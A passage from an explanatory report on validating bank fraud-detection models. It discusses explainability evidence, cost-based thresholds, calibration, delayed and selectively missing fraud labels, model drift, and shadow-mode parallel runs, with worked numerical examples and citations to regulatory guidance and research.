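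Explanations may not help fraud analysts much either. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* by having three professional analysts review real online purchases, 500 in each condition. The analysts took an average of 79 seconds per purchase with the data alone, 51 with a fraud score added, and 67 with the score and a SHAP explanation. Their mistakes cost the shop a similar share of its possible revenue each time, between 8.9% and 9.7%. Deliberately irrelevant explanations, based on details such as the seconds in a timestamp, worked about as well as real ones. But two of the three real explanation methods made the analysts significantly more confident.

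Three analysts are too few for a firm conclusion, and they saw the conditions in sequence, so practice may have affected their speed. Still, the results suggest that a bank should not judge explanations by how much its staff like them. It could instead plant a fault in a test model and see whether reviewers find it.

### Simpler models, constraints and benchmarks

A bank can avoid some of these problems by choosing a model that people can read directly. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. *Explainable Fraud Detection with Deep Symbolic Classification* and *ECSEL* present methods that search for a compact formula. If such a formula relied on the amount matching the opening balance, a reviewer could see it at once.

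Simple models can perform worse than complex ones, though. Uddin and Aziz tested several models on 118,108 real online payments, including 4,133 frauds. Logistic regression caught 36% of the frauds and boosted trees caught 40%. Their precision figures imply that logistic regression also flagged about 3,900 legitimate payments, and the trees about 1,050. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend designing inputs for a simple model, which might narrow the gap.

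Monotonic constraints are a compromise that forces the score to move in only one direction as an input rises. For example, they can ensure that another fraud marker on the receiving account never lowers the score. Reviewers can rely on this however complicated the rest of the model is. But the wrong constraint could hide an important warning sign. Thieves often try a stolen card on a tiny purchase first, and a model whose score is forced to rise with the amount could miss this.

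Reviewers can benchmark any model by scoring the same payments with a second, often simpler model and investigating the largest disagreements. SR 11-7 warned that a disagreement does not prove the new model wrong, and that close agreement can give false comfort. If both models learned from the same bad labels, they will probably make the same mistakes.

### The case against models nobody can explain

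Uddin (2026), in *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking*, takes a strict view: however accurate a fraud model is, a bank cannot deploy it if it cannot explain its decisions. Uddin relies on SR 11-7, which was no longer in force and contained no such ban. The argument can stand without it:

1. A bank should not let a model act on payments without good reason to expect it to work outside the tests.
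2. Test results alone are not enough, because a model can get the right answers for the wrong reasons.
3. The bank can rule that out only if it understands how the model reaches its scores.
4. For complex models, tools such as SHAP do not provide that understanding.
5. The bank should therefore not use complex models.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and PaySim is a good example of the second. Uddin would reject the fourth and accept SHAP as a sufficient explanation. That seems too generous, given how much SHAP's results vary.

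The third premise is the weakest. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* found the PaySim leak because one input performed suspiciously well, not because anyone understood the whole model. Reviewers can also trace where each input comes from, retrain the model without it, or monitor the model on live payments before it can block any. These checks can still miss hidden faults, but fully understanding a simple model would not reveal a mislabelled scam either.

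The conclusion also does not account for how the alternative performs. In the Uddin and Aziz test, using logistic regression instead would have produced nearly four times as many false positives and missed slightly more fraud. The argument is more persuasive for a model that freezes accounts than for one that only triggers a confirmation in the app.

### What supervisors propose

In September 2025, the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, published *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025). The paper suggests that supervisors could allow some complex models that fall short of explainability standards, provided the shortfall is limited and the models perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. It presents its authors' own views and does not bind any supervisor.

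In return, a bank would need substitute controls, which could include frequent stability tests (some by outside parties), closer monitoring, better data management and more human oversight. Under the proposal, circuit breakers would also stop a model automatically in extreme situations, and banks should be ready to stop using a model quickly if its use is high-impact.

Because staff cannot approve each fraud decision, a circuit breaker is more useful here. It could switch the bank back to its old model if the share of blocked payments suddenly tripled. But that share may also jump during an attack, when switching off the new model would help the criminals. The bank should therefore test the old model against an attack before relying on it as a fallback.

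Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also summarise a July 2025 paper by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which takes a similar approach. Insurers could use complex systems with tools such as SHAP, provided they recognise the tools' limits. Insurers that cannot explain a system well enough should consider guardrails and human oversight, or a simpler model where the risks are high. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter about bought-in models. A bank that does not fully understand such a model must not consider it fit for purpose.

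SR 26-2 is less strict than either paper. The American agencies set no explainability standard, so a bank does not need a waiver for a model that is hard to explain. They also do not list substitute controls for such a model.

### Reasons that could help fraudsters

The insurance supervisors recommend adapting explanations to the audience, which is particularly important in fraud detection. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that ordinary customers may best understand a counterfactual explanation, which states what change would have produced a different result. For example, a mortgage applicant could be told to reduce their debt by 15%. In fraud detection, telling a customer that a payment below $480 would have gone through could also help a thief avoid being blocked.

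There is little published evidence on how much fraudsters gain from such reasons. Research on a related risk, loss of privacy, shows that detailed explanations can reveal more than intended. Gul and Homayounvala (2026), in *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, used a fraud model's SHAP values to guess whether transactions had been in its training data. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They had deliberately made the model prone to memorising its data and given the attacker unusually good access, so the risk in an ordinary bank is probably lower.

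A bank can give its validators the full SHAP values and tell the customer only that the device and payee were new. An honest customer can respond by, for example, confirming the payment from their usual phone. But withholding the details does not stop a thief from learning about the model. A thief with a stolen card can try $600, then $500, then $450, and find the limit from the refusals alone.

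## Testing a model on past transactions

To estimate how many frauds a model would catch and how many honest customers it would stop, a bank runs the model on past payments and compares its scores with what the bank has since learned about each payment. A review of the model's design can reveal how it might go wrong but can't provide these numbers. Tests on past payments are inexpensive and harm nobody, but they can make a good model look bad or a bad one look good, partly because the bank never learned whether the payments its old model blocked were fraudulent.

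### Outcomes analysis, holdout samples and back-testing

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies use the term outcomes analysis for comparing a model's outputs with "corresponding real-world outcomes". The comparison should fit the model's purpose, so a model that ranks alerts for analysts needs a different test from one that blocks payments by itself.

A holdout sample is data that developers keep for testing and do not use to build the model. For example, they might set aside a random fifth of last year's payments, train the model on the rest and then check how well it scores the payments they set aside. This helps show whether the model has only memorised its training data.

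In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the OCC defined back-testing as comparing a model's forecasts with actual outcomes from a period the developers did not use to build the model. Testers have to wait until the forecast period ends, so if a model predicts whether a customer will dispute a payment within 120 days, they cannot judge the forecast after only 30. They generally work out the range of results to expect from a sound model and investigate when outcomes fall outside it.

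SR 11-7 stated that results on holdout samples were "not substitutes for back-testing". It gave no reason, but the definitions of the two tests suggest one. A random holdout sample comes from the same months as the training data, so it contains the same scams, the same shopping season and often other payments by the same thieves. A model can do well on it by recognising a gang that no longer appears in later payments. In use, a model scores only payments made after its training data ends, so a later period is a fairer test.

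SR 26-2 no longer contains that statement. It lists tests on unseen data and on later periods as options for developers, and back-testing is now only one of several forms of outcomes analysis. An American bank could therefore rely on a random holdout sample without departing from the guidance, though this would be unwise for a fraud model because fraudsters keep changing their methods.

SR 11-7 also recommended testing an adjusted model and the original against the same outcomes. If the adjusted model did no better, it probably needed more work before replacing the original. This comparison is difficult in fraud detection because the original model has influenced which outcomes the bank can see.

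### Accuracy, precision and ROC-AUC

A medium-sized bank might handle 10 million payments a month, of which 0.05%, or 5,000, are fraudulent. If its model has a recall of 80% and flags 0.2% of legitimate payments, it catches 4,000 frauds and flags 19,990 legitimate payments. Its precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is therefore 4,000 ÷ 23,990, or about 17%.

Accuracy is the share of all payments that a model classifies correctly. This model makes 20,990 mistakes, counting both missed frauds and false positives, so its accuracy is 99.79%. A model that approves every payment makes only 5,000 mistakes, so its accuracy is higher, at 99.95%, even though it catches no fraud.

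Precision and recall avoid this problem because neither counts the millions of legitimate payments that the model rightly leaves alone. Both change with the threshold, so testers calculate them at many thresholds and plot one against the other. The result is a precision-recall curve. Three points on the bank's curve might look like this:

| Threshold | Frauds caught | Recall | Legitimate payments flagged | Precision |
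|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,500 | 50% | 1,999 | 56% |
| Medium | 4,000 | 80% | 19,990 | 17% |
| Low | 4,750 | 95% | 199,900 | 2.3% |

The area under this curve, PR-AUC, summarises it in one number. Random scores would give this bank a PR-AUC of about 0.0005, which is its fraud rate, so even a model with a PR-AUC of 0.2 could be useful.

Researchers more often report ROC-AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the share of legitimate payments that the model flags. This area equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen fraud higher than a randomly chosen legitimate payment, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Joining the three points in the table with straight lines, and extending them to the ends of the chart, gives an area of about 0.97. Even with this high ROC-AUC, the model flags 42 legitimate payments for every fraud it catches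 at the low threshold.

ROC-AUC is misleading here because 1% of legitimate payments is a small distance on the chart but nearly 100,000 payments at the bank. Suppose another model also catches 80% of frauds but flags 1% of legitimate payments instead of 0.2%. Its precision would be below 4%, but if every point on the ROC curve shifted by the same 0.8 percentage points, the area under it would shrink by only about 0.008.

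Experiments on real payments show the same problem. In *TRIDENT-Seq*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared versions of a model for the payment company Ant International. They measured recall when each version could flag only 0.5% of payments, the share the company acts on. On digital-wallet payments, one version had a ROC-AUC of 0.934 and caught 17% of the fraud, while a second had a lower ROC-AUC, 0.916, but caught 28%. They trained each version only once for this comparison, but the second version's recall typically varied by about three percentage points when they repeated its final training, so chance probably does not explain the gap.

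### Samples that flatter a model

Because fraud is rare, testers often keep every fraud but only a small share of the legitimate payments. *SR-Fraud* (2026), for example, uses 16,140 payments from nine weeks of a real payment stream, and 5% of them are fraudulent. This sampling leaves recall unchanged but inflates precision. If the medium-sized bank kept its 5,000 frauds and a random 95,000 legitimate payments, its model would still catch 4,000 frauds but flag only 190 legitimate payments. Its precision would appear to be 95% instead of 17%.

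The bank can correct this by counting each false positive 105 times, because each legitimate payment in the sample stands for about 105 in the full data. Han and colleagues weight their test payments on the same principle. A reviewer who sees a very high precision should ask what share of the test payments were frauds.

The number of frauds in a test also limits how precisely it can measure a model's performance. In *SR-Fraud*, the weekly count ranges from 38 to 235. If a model's true recall is 80%, a test on 38 frauds could easily give a figure anywhere from 67% to 93%, while a test on 5,000 would normally give one between 79% and 81%. These ranges assume that frauds are independent. The real uncertainty is larger, because a gang that uses the same trick on 200 customers will often succeed or fail with all of them.

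Counting frauds also doesn't measure how much money the model saves. Suppose the 4,000 frauds that the model catches average $100 and the 1,000 it misses average $2,100. The model catches 80% of the frauds but only 16% of the stolen money. *SR-Fraud* therefore also reports recall weighted by value.

Testers should also break the results down by type of customer. In the small-merchant business that Han and colleagues studied, 77% of payments came with no activity history, but these carried less than 15% of the fraud risk. A model could be useless on those payments and still have good overall recall. If new customers later became more common or more attractive to thieves, the model's performance would suddenly get worse.

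### A threshold based on costs

To choose a threshold, the bank needs to know what a missed fraud and a false positive each cost. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if the bank approves a fraud, and *c* the cost of blocking a legitimate payment. The expected costs are:

Approving the payment: p × L

Blocking the payment: (1 − p) × c

Blocking is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to:

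p > c ÷ (L + c)

If a fraud costs $500 and a false positive costs $10, the threshold for blocking a payment is a fraud probability of 10 ÷ 510, or about 2%. The bank should block a payment even when it is almost 98% likely to be legitimate, because preventing one fraud saves as much as 50 false positives cost.

The formula applies to the extra payments flagged when the threshold is lowered, not to the average flagged payment. Moving from the high threshold in the table to the medium one catches 1,500 more frauds and flags 17,991 more legitimate payments, or 12 for each extra fraud, which is well worth it. Moving from medium to low flags 240 more legitimate payments for each extra fraud, which is far too many. The total monthly cost is about $1.27 million at the high threshold, $700,000 at the medium one and $2.12 million at the low one, compared with $2.5 million if the bank approved every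 payment.

A single threshold is a simplification because *L* depends on the payment amount. If a false positive still costs $10, the bank should block a $20 payment only if the chance of fraud exceeds 33%, but a $5,000 payment if it exceeds 0.2%.

The bank can usually calculate *L* from its records, but *c* is often close to a guess. *c* includes the lost fee, the customer service call, and perhaps the chance that an annoyed customer leaves. If *c* were actually $50 instead of $10, the high threshold would become cheaper than the medium one, at about $1.35 million compared with $1.5 million. Validators should therefore check whether the chosen threshold still makes sense under other plausible values of *c*.

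The bank also has to decide whose losses to count. If *L* and *c* cover only the bank's own losses, it will stop hardly any of the scams it does not have to refund, and the formula will leave out most of the harm to customers whose payments the bank wrongly blocks.

### Why the scores must be calibrated

The cost formula works only if *p* is a real probability. A model is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequency of fraud. For example, about 2% of the payments it scores at 2% should be fraudulent. Neither of the two curves can show whether a model is calibrated. If a developer halved every score from a calibrated model, the payments would stay in the same order and both curves would look the same, but a payment with a 3% chance of fraud would now score 1.5% and pass a 2% threshold. In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the OCC note more generally that some tests are better at checking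 how well a model ranks cases, and others at checking whether its forecasts are accurate in absolute terms.

Training methods often distort the scores. Developers commonly give frauds extra weight because they are rare and would otherwise have little effect on the model. Han and colleagues set the weights so that frauds and legitimate payments have equal total weight. The distortion does no harm at Ant International, which acts on a fixed share of payments with the highest scores and so needs only the ranking.

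The same weighting could be disastrous at the medium-sized bank, which has 1,999 legitimate payments for every fraud. Equal weighting would multiply the odds of fraud in the model's scores by about 1,999, so a payment with a true 2% chance of fraud would score about 98%. If the bank blocked every payment scoring above 2%, it would block payments with about a one-in-100,000 chance of fraud.

Developers can correct such scores with a formula or by fitting them to recent outcomes. Testers can then group payments by score and count the frauds in each group. Among 50,000 payments that score about 2%, they should find about 1,000 frauds, though chance could put the count anywhere from 940 to 1,060. If they find only 500, the scores are twice as high as they should be, and a bank that blocks payments at a score of 2% is blocking them at a true fraud probability of 1%. An isolation forest's score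 is not a probability, so the bank would have to convert it to one before using the formula.

### Splitting the data by time

Testers split past payments by date to imitate real use. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, Nahimana and Gaba (2026) used 9.5 million simulated transactions, of which about 0.1% were money laundering. They trained models on the earliest 6.65 million, used the next 1.43 million to tune them and choose thresholds, and kept the latest 1.43 million for the final test. They calculated every input using only the account's earlier transactions.

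The separate middle period matters because a threshold chosen on the final test data would be fitted to chance patterns in that data. Nahimana and Gaba aimed for a precision of about 90% in the middle period, and one boosted-tree model then achieved 89% in the final period, so the threshold carried over well, at least in a simulation. But the model raised only 72 alerts, 64 of them correct, in a period with roughly 1,400 laundering transactions. Its recall was below 5% and its PR-AUC was 0.047, so reporting only the precision would have made the model look far more useful than it was.

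### Labels that arrive late

A bank can rarely test a model on last month's payments, because many victims have not yet noticed the theft. Han and colleagues tracked how quickly reports of fraud arrived for payments made in April and May 2026:

| Days after the payment | Share of fraud reports received |
|---|---|
| 30 | 66% |
| 60 | 86% |
| 90 | 94% |
| 120 | 98% |

These are shares of the reports received by late October, so the true figures are slightly lower.

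If the medium-sized bank had the same delays and tested its model after 30 days, it would know of about 3,300 of its 5,000 frauds and treat the other 1,700 as legitimate. The measured recall would still be about 80% if reports arrived equally fast for frauds the model flagged and frauds it missed. But the model's precision would appear to be 11% instead of 17%, because about 1,400 correctly flagged frauds would count as false positives.

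*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a detector that flagged accounts that were not on the platform's list of known fraudsters at the time. The platform banned many of these accounts in later fraud cases, so judging the detector by the original list would have underestimated its precision.

The simplest way to deal with late fraud reports is to wait for them. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk on fraud detection at the payment company Stripe, Manapat described training a model at the end of December on payments from January to September and testing it on payments from October. This gave disputes 60 days to arrive. If fraud reports had come in at the pace seen at Ant International, about 14% would still have been missing. A longer gap gives more complete labels, but it also means testing the model on older frauds.

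A bank can also estimate the final number of frauds from the early reports. If it normally receives 66% of reports within 30 days and has 3,300 after 30 days, it can expect about 5,000 in total. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that this works only while the pace of reporting stays stable and the early reports resemble the later ones. At Ant International, 67% of reports for April's payments arrived within 30 days, compared with 64% for May's, a difference large enough to put such an estimate off by about 5%. The early reports may also contain too few of the subtle frauds, because a customer will probably report an emptied account sooner than a string of $9 charges.

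For models whose outcomes take a long time to arrive, SR 11-7 sensibly recommended early-warning measures soon after launch, in addition to back-testing over the full period.

### Payments the old model blocked

Some transactions never receive a label. If the old model blocked a payment, no money moved and nobody will dispute it, so the bank may never find out whether it was fraudulent. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), late labels only make a test out of date, provided the delay does not depend on the model or the label. The test becomes biased when the model's own decisions determine which outcomes the bank sees.

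The bias can be large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose the old model blocked 4,000 of the medium-sized bank's 5,000 frauds, and a new model would have caught 3,900 of those plus 500 of the 1,000 that got through. The new model's true recall is 88%, compared with 80% for the old one. But if the bank tests the new model only on payments that the old model approved, it will measure a recall of 50% (500 of 1,000 frauds) and might well reject the better model.

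Counting every blocked payment as fraud creates a different error. The old model's 19,990 false positives would be labelled as fraud, and a new model that correctly approved those payments would appear to miss thousands of frauds. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that later models then learn from these wrong labels. Those models would continue to flag customers whom the old model wrongly blocked.

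Statisticians usually correct for unrepresentative samples by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of cases. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such methods often fail when past decisions have hidden the outcomes. For example, if a bank's old model blocked every large payment from a new device to a new payee, the bank has no outcomes for such payments to give more weight to.

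Manapat reports that when Stripe retrained its model after a year, the new model did much worse than the old one had, on the same amount of data with the same inputs. The main cause was that the old model had been blocking payments all year, which changed the data. Manapat says fraudsters do adapt, but that this was not the reason for such a large drop.

### Letting some flagged payments through

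The bank can recover the missing outcomes by approving a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block. Suppose it lets through 1% of flagged payments. The old model flags 23,990 a month, so about 240 go through. After the usual wait, the bank finds that about 40 were frauds and 200 were legitimate. Each of these 240 payments represents 100 flagged payments, so the bank gives each a weight of 100 and estimates that the model caught 4,000 frauds and flagged 20,000 legitimate payments. The 1,000 frauds that the model missed have a weight of 1 because the bank approved all unflagged payments. The estimated recall is therefore 4,000 ÷ 5,000, or 80%.

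Testers can use the same weighted payments to compare any number of new models, including models devised after the payments took place, and to see what would happen at a different threshold.

The experiment costs the bank about $20,000 a month in fraud, less about $2,000 saved by not blocking the 200 honest payments. The results are rather imprecise because they depend on only about 40 frauds. The estimated recall could be anywhere from about 73% to 84% by chance. Combining several months of data would narrow the range. Releasing a larger share of payments would also narrow it, but would cost more.

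Manapat describes an experiment with a release rate of 5% and a weight of 20. In a refined version, the company releases more payments just above the threshold, where it is least sure, and very few with the highest scores, which are almost certainly fraudulent. It weights each released payment by one divided by its chance of release. This costs less but can make the results unstable. If the company releases only one in 10,000 of the payments with the highest scores, each one released counts as 10,000 payments. Stripe's estimates over a rolling 90 days jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the period.

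Repeated attempts are another difficulty. If a bank randomly lets through 1% of the payments it would otherwise block, and decides on each attempt separately, a thief who tries a stolen card ten times has a nearly 10% chance of getting at least one payment through. The attempts are also not independent, which makes statistics based on them less reliable. Manapat therefore recommends making one random decision for the whole session.

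The objection to this practice is that the bank knowingly lets fraud happen. It has flagged these 240 payments, expects about one in six to be fraudulent, and approves them anyway. About 40 people a month become victims of fraud the bank could have stopped. A refund makes up for most of the harm to a cardholder, though the merchant may bear the loss instead. A pensioner tricked into sending an instant transfer may never recover the money, and did not consent to the experiment.

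But a bank that never checks its blocked payments does not know how many honest customers it is turning away. In this example there are almost 20,000 a month, and a better model might avoid blocking most of them. Random release therefore seems defensible for small card payments where the bank guarantees a refund, but hard to defend for instant transfers. For those, the bank could have analysts investigate a random sample of blocked payments instead. This is slower, and the labels are less reliable because a scam victim may insist that the payment is genuine, but the payments stay blocked during the investigation.

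Such a sample must include some payments that look only mildly suspicious. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) studies insurers, which have a similar problem because they can investigate only some claims. Always choosing the most suspicious claims finds fraud efficiently, but it can prevent a model from learning the true pattern, however much data the insurer collects. The paper considers choosing claims at random, with more suspicious claims more likely to be chosen, which still finds a good deal of fraud.

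Late labels make even random checks less useful. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) allows automatic decisions only while recent random audits provide strong enough evidence that the error rate is low. In an experiment on card payments with 10% audited, the evidence was strong enough 25.4% of the time when labels arrived immediately, but only 2.9% when they arrived seven periods late.

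### How much models decline over time

Models often perform worse when tested on a later period than on a random holdout sample, and the size of the drop depends heavily on the model. Uddin tested several models on IEEE-CIS, a public set of 590,540 online payments. They included an LSTM (a neural network that reads payments in sequence), XGBoost (which builds boosted trees), and a combination that averages the scores of the two. One test split the payments at random, and another trained the models on the earliest 75% of payments and tested them on the latest 25%.

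| Model | ROC-AUC, random split | ROC-AUC, later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.9205 | 0.8579 | −0.0626 |
| XGBoost | 0.9021 | 0.9004 | −0.0017 |
| Combination | 0.9289 | 0.8898 | −0.0391 |

A bank that used only a random holdout sample would have chosen the combination, but XGBoost alone scored higher in the later period. Uddin quotes sentences from SR 11-7 that do not appear in it, which is a reason for some caution about the paper, although the measurements do not depend on them. The measurements are also limited because ROC-AUC does not show how many frauds each model would catch at a usable threshold. In addition, the later period began where the training data ended. A real bank would have to leave a gap of some months for late labels to arrive, so its models might decline more.

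Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, examined the same payments and found little decline. Of 428 inputs, 190 had clearly shifted between the first half of the data and the second, but the loss of performance was "absent or inconsistent", so Dasari rejected the dataset as unsuitable for experiments on retraining. The choice of model may explain why the two papers' results differ. Dasari used a simple linear model, and the boosted trees in Uddin's test hardly declined either. Uddin's LSTM may have relied on sequences of payments that changed more than the individual inputs did. A bank should not assume that a shift in its data has damaged its model, or that its model has held up because another did on the same data.

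Anomaly detectors can also become less accurate over time. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested isolation forests over four successive periods and found that PR-AUC fell by 45% to 49% between the first and the last. Part of this fall may not reflect worse detection, because PR-AUC also tends to fall when fraud becomes rarer. But between the second and third periods, when PR-AUC fell most steeply, the fraud rate dropped by only about a tenth, from 3.49% to 3.13%, which can hardly explain most of the loss. Retraining helped a little but did not stop the decline.

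These experiments can help a team decide, before a model goes into use, how often to retrain it. Dasari compared schedules on simulated data and on records of network intrusions and loan defaults. For models that stayed fixed between retrainings, a regular schedule worked better than waiting for errors to rise, except when old patterns kept coming back. The experiments assumed that the correct answer arrived immediately after each prediction. A fraud team that waits three months for its labels would notice rising errors much later, which makes a regular schedule look even better. Automatic alarms also worked poorly when fraud was rare. On the IEEE-CIS payments, one drift detector used all its allowed retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 set-ups.

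Real fraud can change abruptly. In *SR-Fraud*, the weekly number of frauds stayed between 38 and 90 for seven weeks and then jumped to 235. A test that ended in the seventh week would have missed the surge. Banks should therefore test a model on several separate periods and report the worst result along with the average.

### Fraudsters who respond to being blocked

The sequence of payments in even a perfect historical record is fixed, but a thief reacts to what the bank does. Han and colleagues traced a case in which someone, after a rejection, tried again with a new card on the same device and internet connection. After a second rejection, the person changed both the card and the device, and the third attempt went through 120 seconds after the first. In a group of payment histories dominated by this kind of evasion, people typically tried again within about five minutes, and nearly always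 at the same merchant.

This makes a model's recall on past payments overstate the protection it provides. Suppose a model blocks 80% of fraudulent attempts and every thief tries up to three times. If each attempt had the same independent chance of being blocked, the model would block all three attempts for only 51% of thieves, and almost half would succeed. But a thief's attempts resemble each other, and a good model assigns a higher risk after each rejection, so the true share stopped could be higher. Testers can estimate it better by counting the thieves who succeeded at least once instead of the attempts the model flagged.

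Past transactions don't show what a thief would have done after being blocked. If a thief's third attempt succeeded, the record contains no fourth, because the thief already had the money. When the new model would have blocked that third attempt, a test on past data counts the fraud as prevented, though the thief might have succeeded with another card two minutes later. The bank can find out what thieves do next only when the new model starts blocking live payments.

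## Parallel running and staged release

In parallel running, also called shadow mode, the new model scores every payment as it arrives, but the current model still makes all the decisions. In a staged release, the new model decides a small share of payments, and the bank raises that share as long as nothing goes wrong. In a randomised comparison, or A/B test, the bank randomly assigns customers or payments to the two models and compares the results.

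| Method | Who decides live payments | What it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | The current model | How both models score exactly the same payments | Nobody reacts to the new model's decisions |
| Staged release | The new model, for a small share | Whether systems, staff and customers cope, while the possible damage is still small | The share may be unusual, for instance if it contains only small payments |
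| Randomised comparison | Each model, for its own random group | How much of a change in losses the new model caused | Needs a very large number of payments |

*Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026), which covers models that sort internet traffic, describes shadow running as the usual first step, followed by a gradual or immediate switch. A bank can also combine a staged release with a small randomised comparison by releasing a model to 1% of customers chosen at random.

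### Parallel outcomes analysis in the guidance

SR 11-7, issued by the OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve, recommends "parallel outcomes analysis" for models that a bank has adjusted because of new data, new techniques or declining performance. The bank tests the original and adjusted models against the same outcomes. "Parallel" refers to this comparison, so the bank can do the whole analysis on past payments. A parallel run on live payments is one way to collect the evidence.

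Parts of SR 26-2 support parallel running, although it doesn't use the word "parallel". The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that testing may include a comparison of alternative methodologies, and that outcomes analysis "can take many forms". They also mention performance thresholds and procedures for dealing with problems before and after approval. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, they suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely, and a staged release does both.

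Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (2023) kept the term in the original text of SS1/23, which it has since updated. It expected banks to compare a model's outputs from before and after a material change against actual outcomes. The expectation included gradual changes in models that adapt by themselves, which would cover a fraud detector that retrains automatically. None of these texts sets a minimum length for the comparison.

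### Setting up a parallel run

The bank should write down the pass criteria before the run starts. For example, the new model might have to catch more fraud than the current one without flagging more payments, answer 99.9% of requests in time, and avoid a sharp fall in recall for any large group of customers. Without fixed criteria, the team can choose a measure afterwards that favours the new model. If it compared two equally good models on 20 independent measures, there would be a 64% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level on at least one measure.

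During the run, the payment system sends the new model a copy of each request. The system must not wait for the reply, or a slow new model would delay real payments. Even then, if both models look up customers' histories in the same database, the extra lookups may slow down the current model.

The team then has to check that the new model receives the right inputs. If the copy of a payment sent to the new model arrives two seconds late, the count of the customer's payments in the past hour may already include that payment. To find such errors, the team can take a day's logged payments, recalculate the inputs and scores on the developers' own system, and compare them with the live ones. Large differences usually mean that the two systems prepare the data differently, such as when one passes amounts in cents and the other in dollars.

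For each payment, the log should contain the inputs, both scores, the model versions, the decision that each score implies, the actual decision and the response time. The team adds the outcome later. The log should also include every payment that the new model failed to score. These failures are more likely at busy times and for customers with long histories, so leaving them out could make the model look better than it is.

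An average response time does not show how long the slowest responses take. Han and colleagues report that their model at Ant International takes 47 milliseconds on average, but 1% of responses take longer than 80 milliseconds, against a limit of 120. Retrieving the payment history takes another 50 to 60 milliseconds, and the whole process has to finish within 250. A parallel run in a quiet month does not test the load of the busiest shopping day, but replaying recorded payments at several times the normal speed can imitate it.

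Some faults appear only under live conditions. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to the AI components of robots and other embodied agents, first in isolation and then in shadow mode. The isolated tests missed every fault in how the system retried failed actions, while shadow mode reliably exposed them because it used live timing. Robots are only a rough analogy, but payment systems also resend requests that go unanswered, so a slow model might receive the same payment twice.

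To compare the models' decisions fairly, the team should set the thresholds so that both flag the same number of payments, because a new model that flags twice as many will nearly always catch more fraud. Analysts can then look at a sample of the payments on which the models disagree. They may spot an obvious mistake weeks before the first fraud reports arrive. For example, a model might flag everyone a certain employer pays on Fridays.

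### How long to run

Take again the medium-sized bank with 10 million payments and 5,000 frauds a month. Suppose that in one week the new model catches 75 frauds that the current one misses, and misses 50 that the current one catches. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two methods on the same cases, uses only these disagreements. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. With *b* for the frauds that only the new model catches and *c* for those that only the current one catches:

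z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c) = (75 − 50) ÷ √125 ≈ 2.2

If the two models were equally good, *z* would fall beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time, so this result is statistically significant at the 5% level. After four weeks at the same rates, the counts would be 300 and 200, and *z* would be 100 ÷ √500, or about 4.5. Equally good models would show a difference that large in fewer than one in 100,000 runs.

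One week is still too short to plan for. Even if 75 and 50 are the true weekly averages, the actual counts will vary, so a one-week run would reach the 1.96 threshold only about 60% of the time, compared with about 99% for a four-week run. The new model's recall is 2 percentage points higher in both cases, but the plausible range for the true gain is from a quarter of a point to nearly 4 points after one week, and from 1.1 to 2.9 points after four.

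These figures overstate the evidence because gangs repeat similar frauds, so the disagreements between the models are not all independent. If the disagreements came in groups of five similar frauds, with all five favouring the same model, *z* after four weeks would fall from 4.5 to 2.0.

The bank also has to wait for fraud reports. If they came in as fast as Ant International's, about 94% would arrive within 90 days. With a 90-day wait after the last payment, a one-week run would take 97 days in total and a four-week run 118, so quadrupling the run lengthens the whole test by only about a fifth. The team should not check *z* every day and stop as soon as it passes 1.96, because repeated checks make a significant result more likely to occur by chance.

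The calculation assumes the bank knows which blocked payments were fraudulent, but it usually does not. The 75 frauds that the current model missed went through, so victims will report most of them. To find the other 50, analysts have to investigate payments that the current model blocked and the new one would have approved. They can ignore payments that both models flagged, since these do not affect the test. If they have time for only a random 10% of the relevant payments, they will find about five frauds a week, each representing ten. The added uncertainty from sampling reduces *z* to about 1.0 after one week and 2.1 after four.

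Nahimana and Gaba propose three to six months of shadow mode for detecting money laundering in Rwandan mobile money, with the new model running beside the existing rules. They have tested their system only on simulated data, and they give no calculation for the length of the shadow period. That length seems reasonable because money laundering cases are confirmed months after the transactions. The medium-sized bank's four weeks of scoring and three months of waiting add up to a similar period.

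### What a parallel run cannot show

During a parallel run, customers and thieves respond only to the current model. Suppose the new model would have blocked a thief's first purchase, but the current one approves it and the thief uses the card five more times. In the log, the new model may appear to have caught six frauds. In real use, it would have blocked the first purchase, and the thief might then have switched to a card that it failed to recognise as stolen.

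The current model's decisions also affect the new model's inputs. If the current model approves a customer's first transfer to a fraudster, the fraudster's account is a familiar payee by the time of the second, so the new model may give the second transfer a low score. If the new model had been live, it might have blocked the first transfer, and the payee would still have been new. In this case, the parallel run makes the new model look worse than it is.

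The bank can count the honest customers whose payments the new model would have stopped, but it can't tell how many of them would have called the bank, tried again or paid with another bank's card.

### Releasing the model in stages

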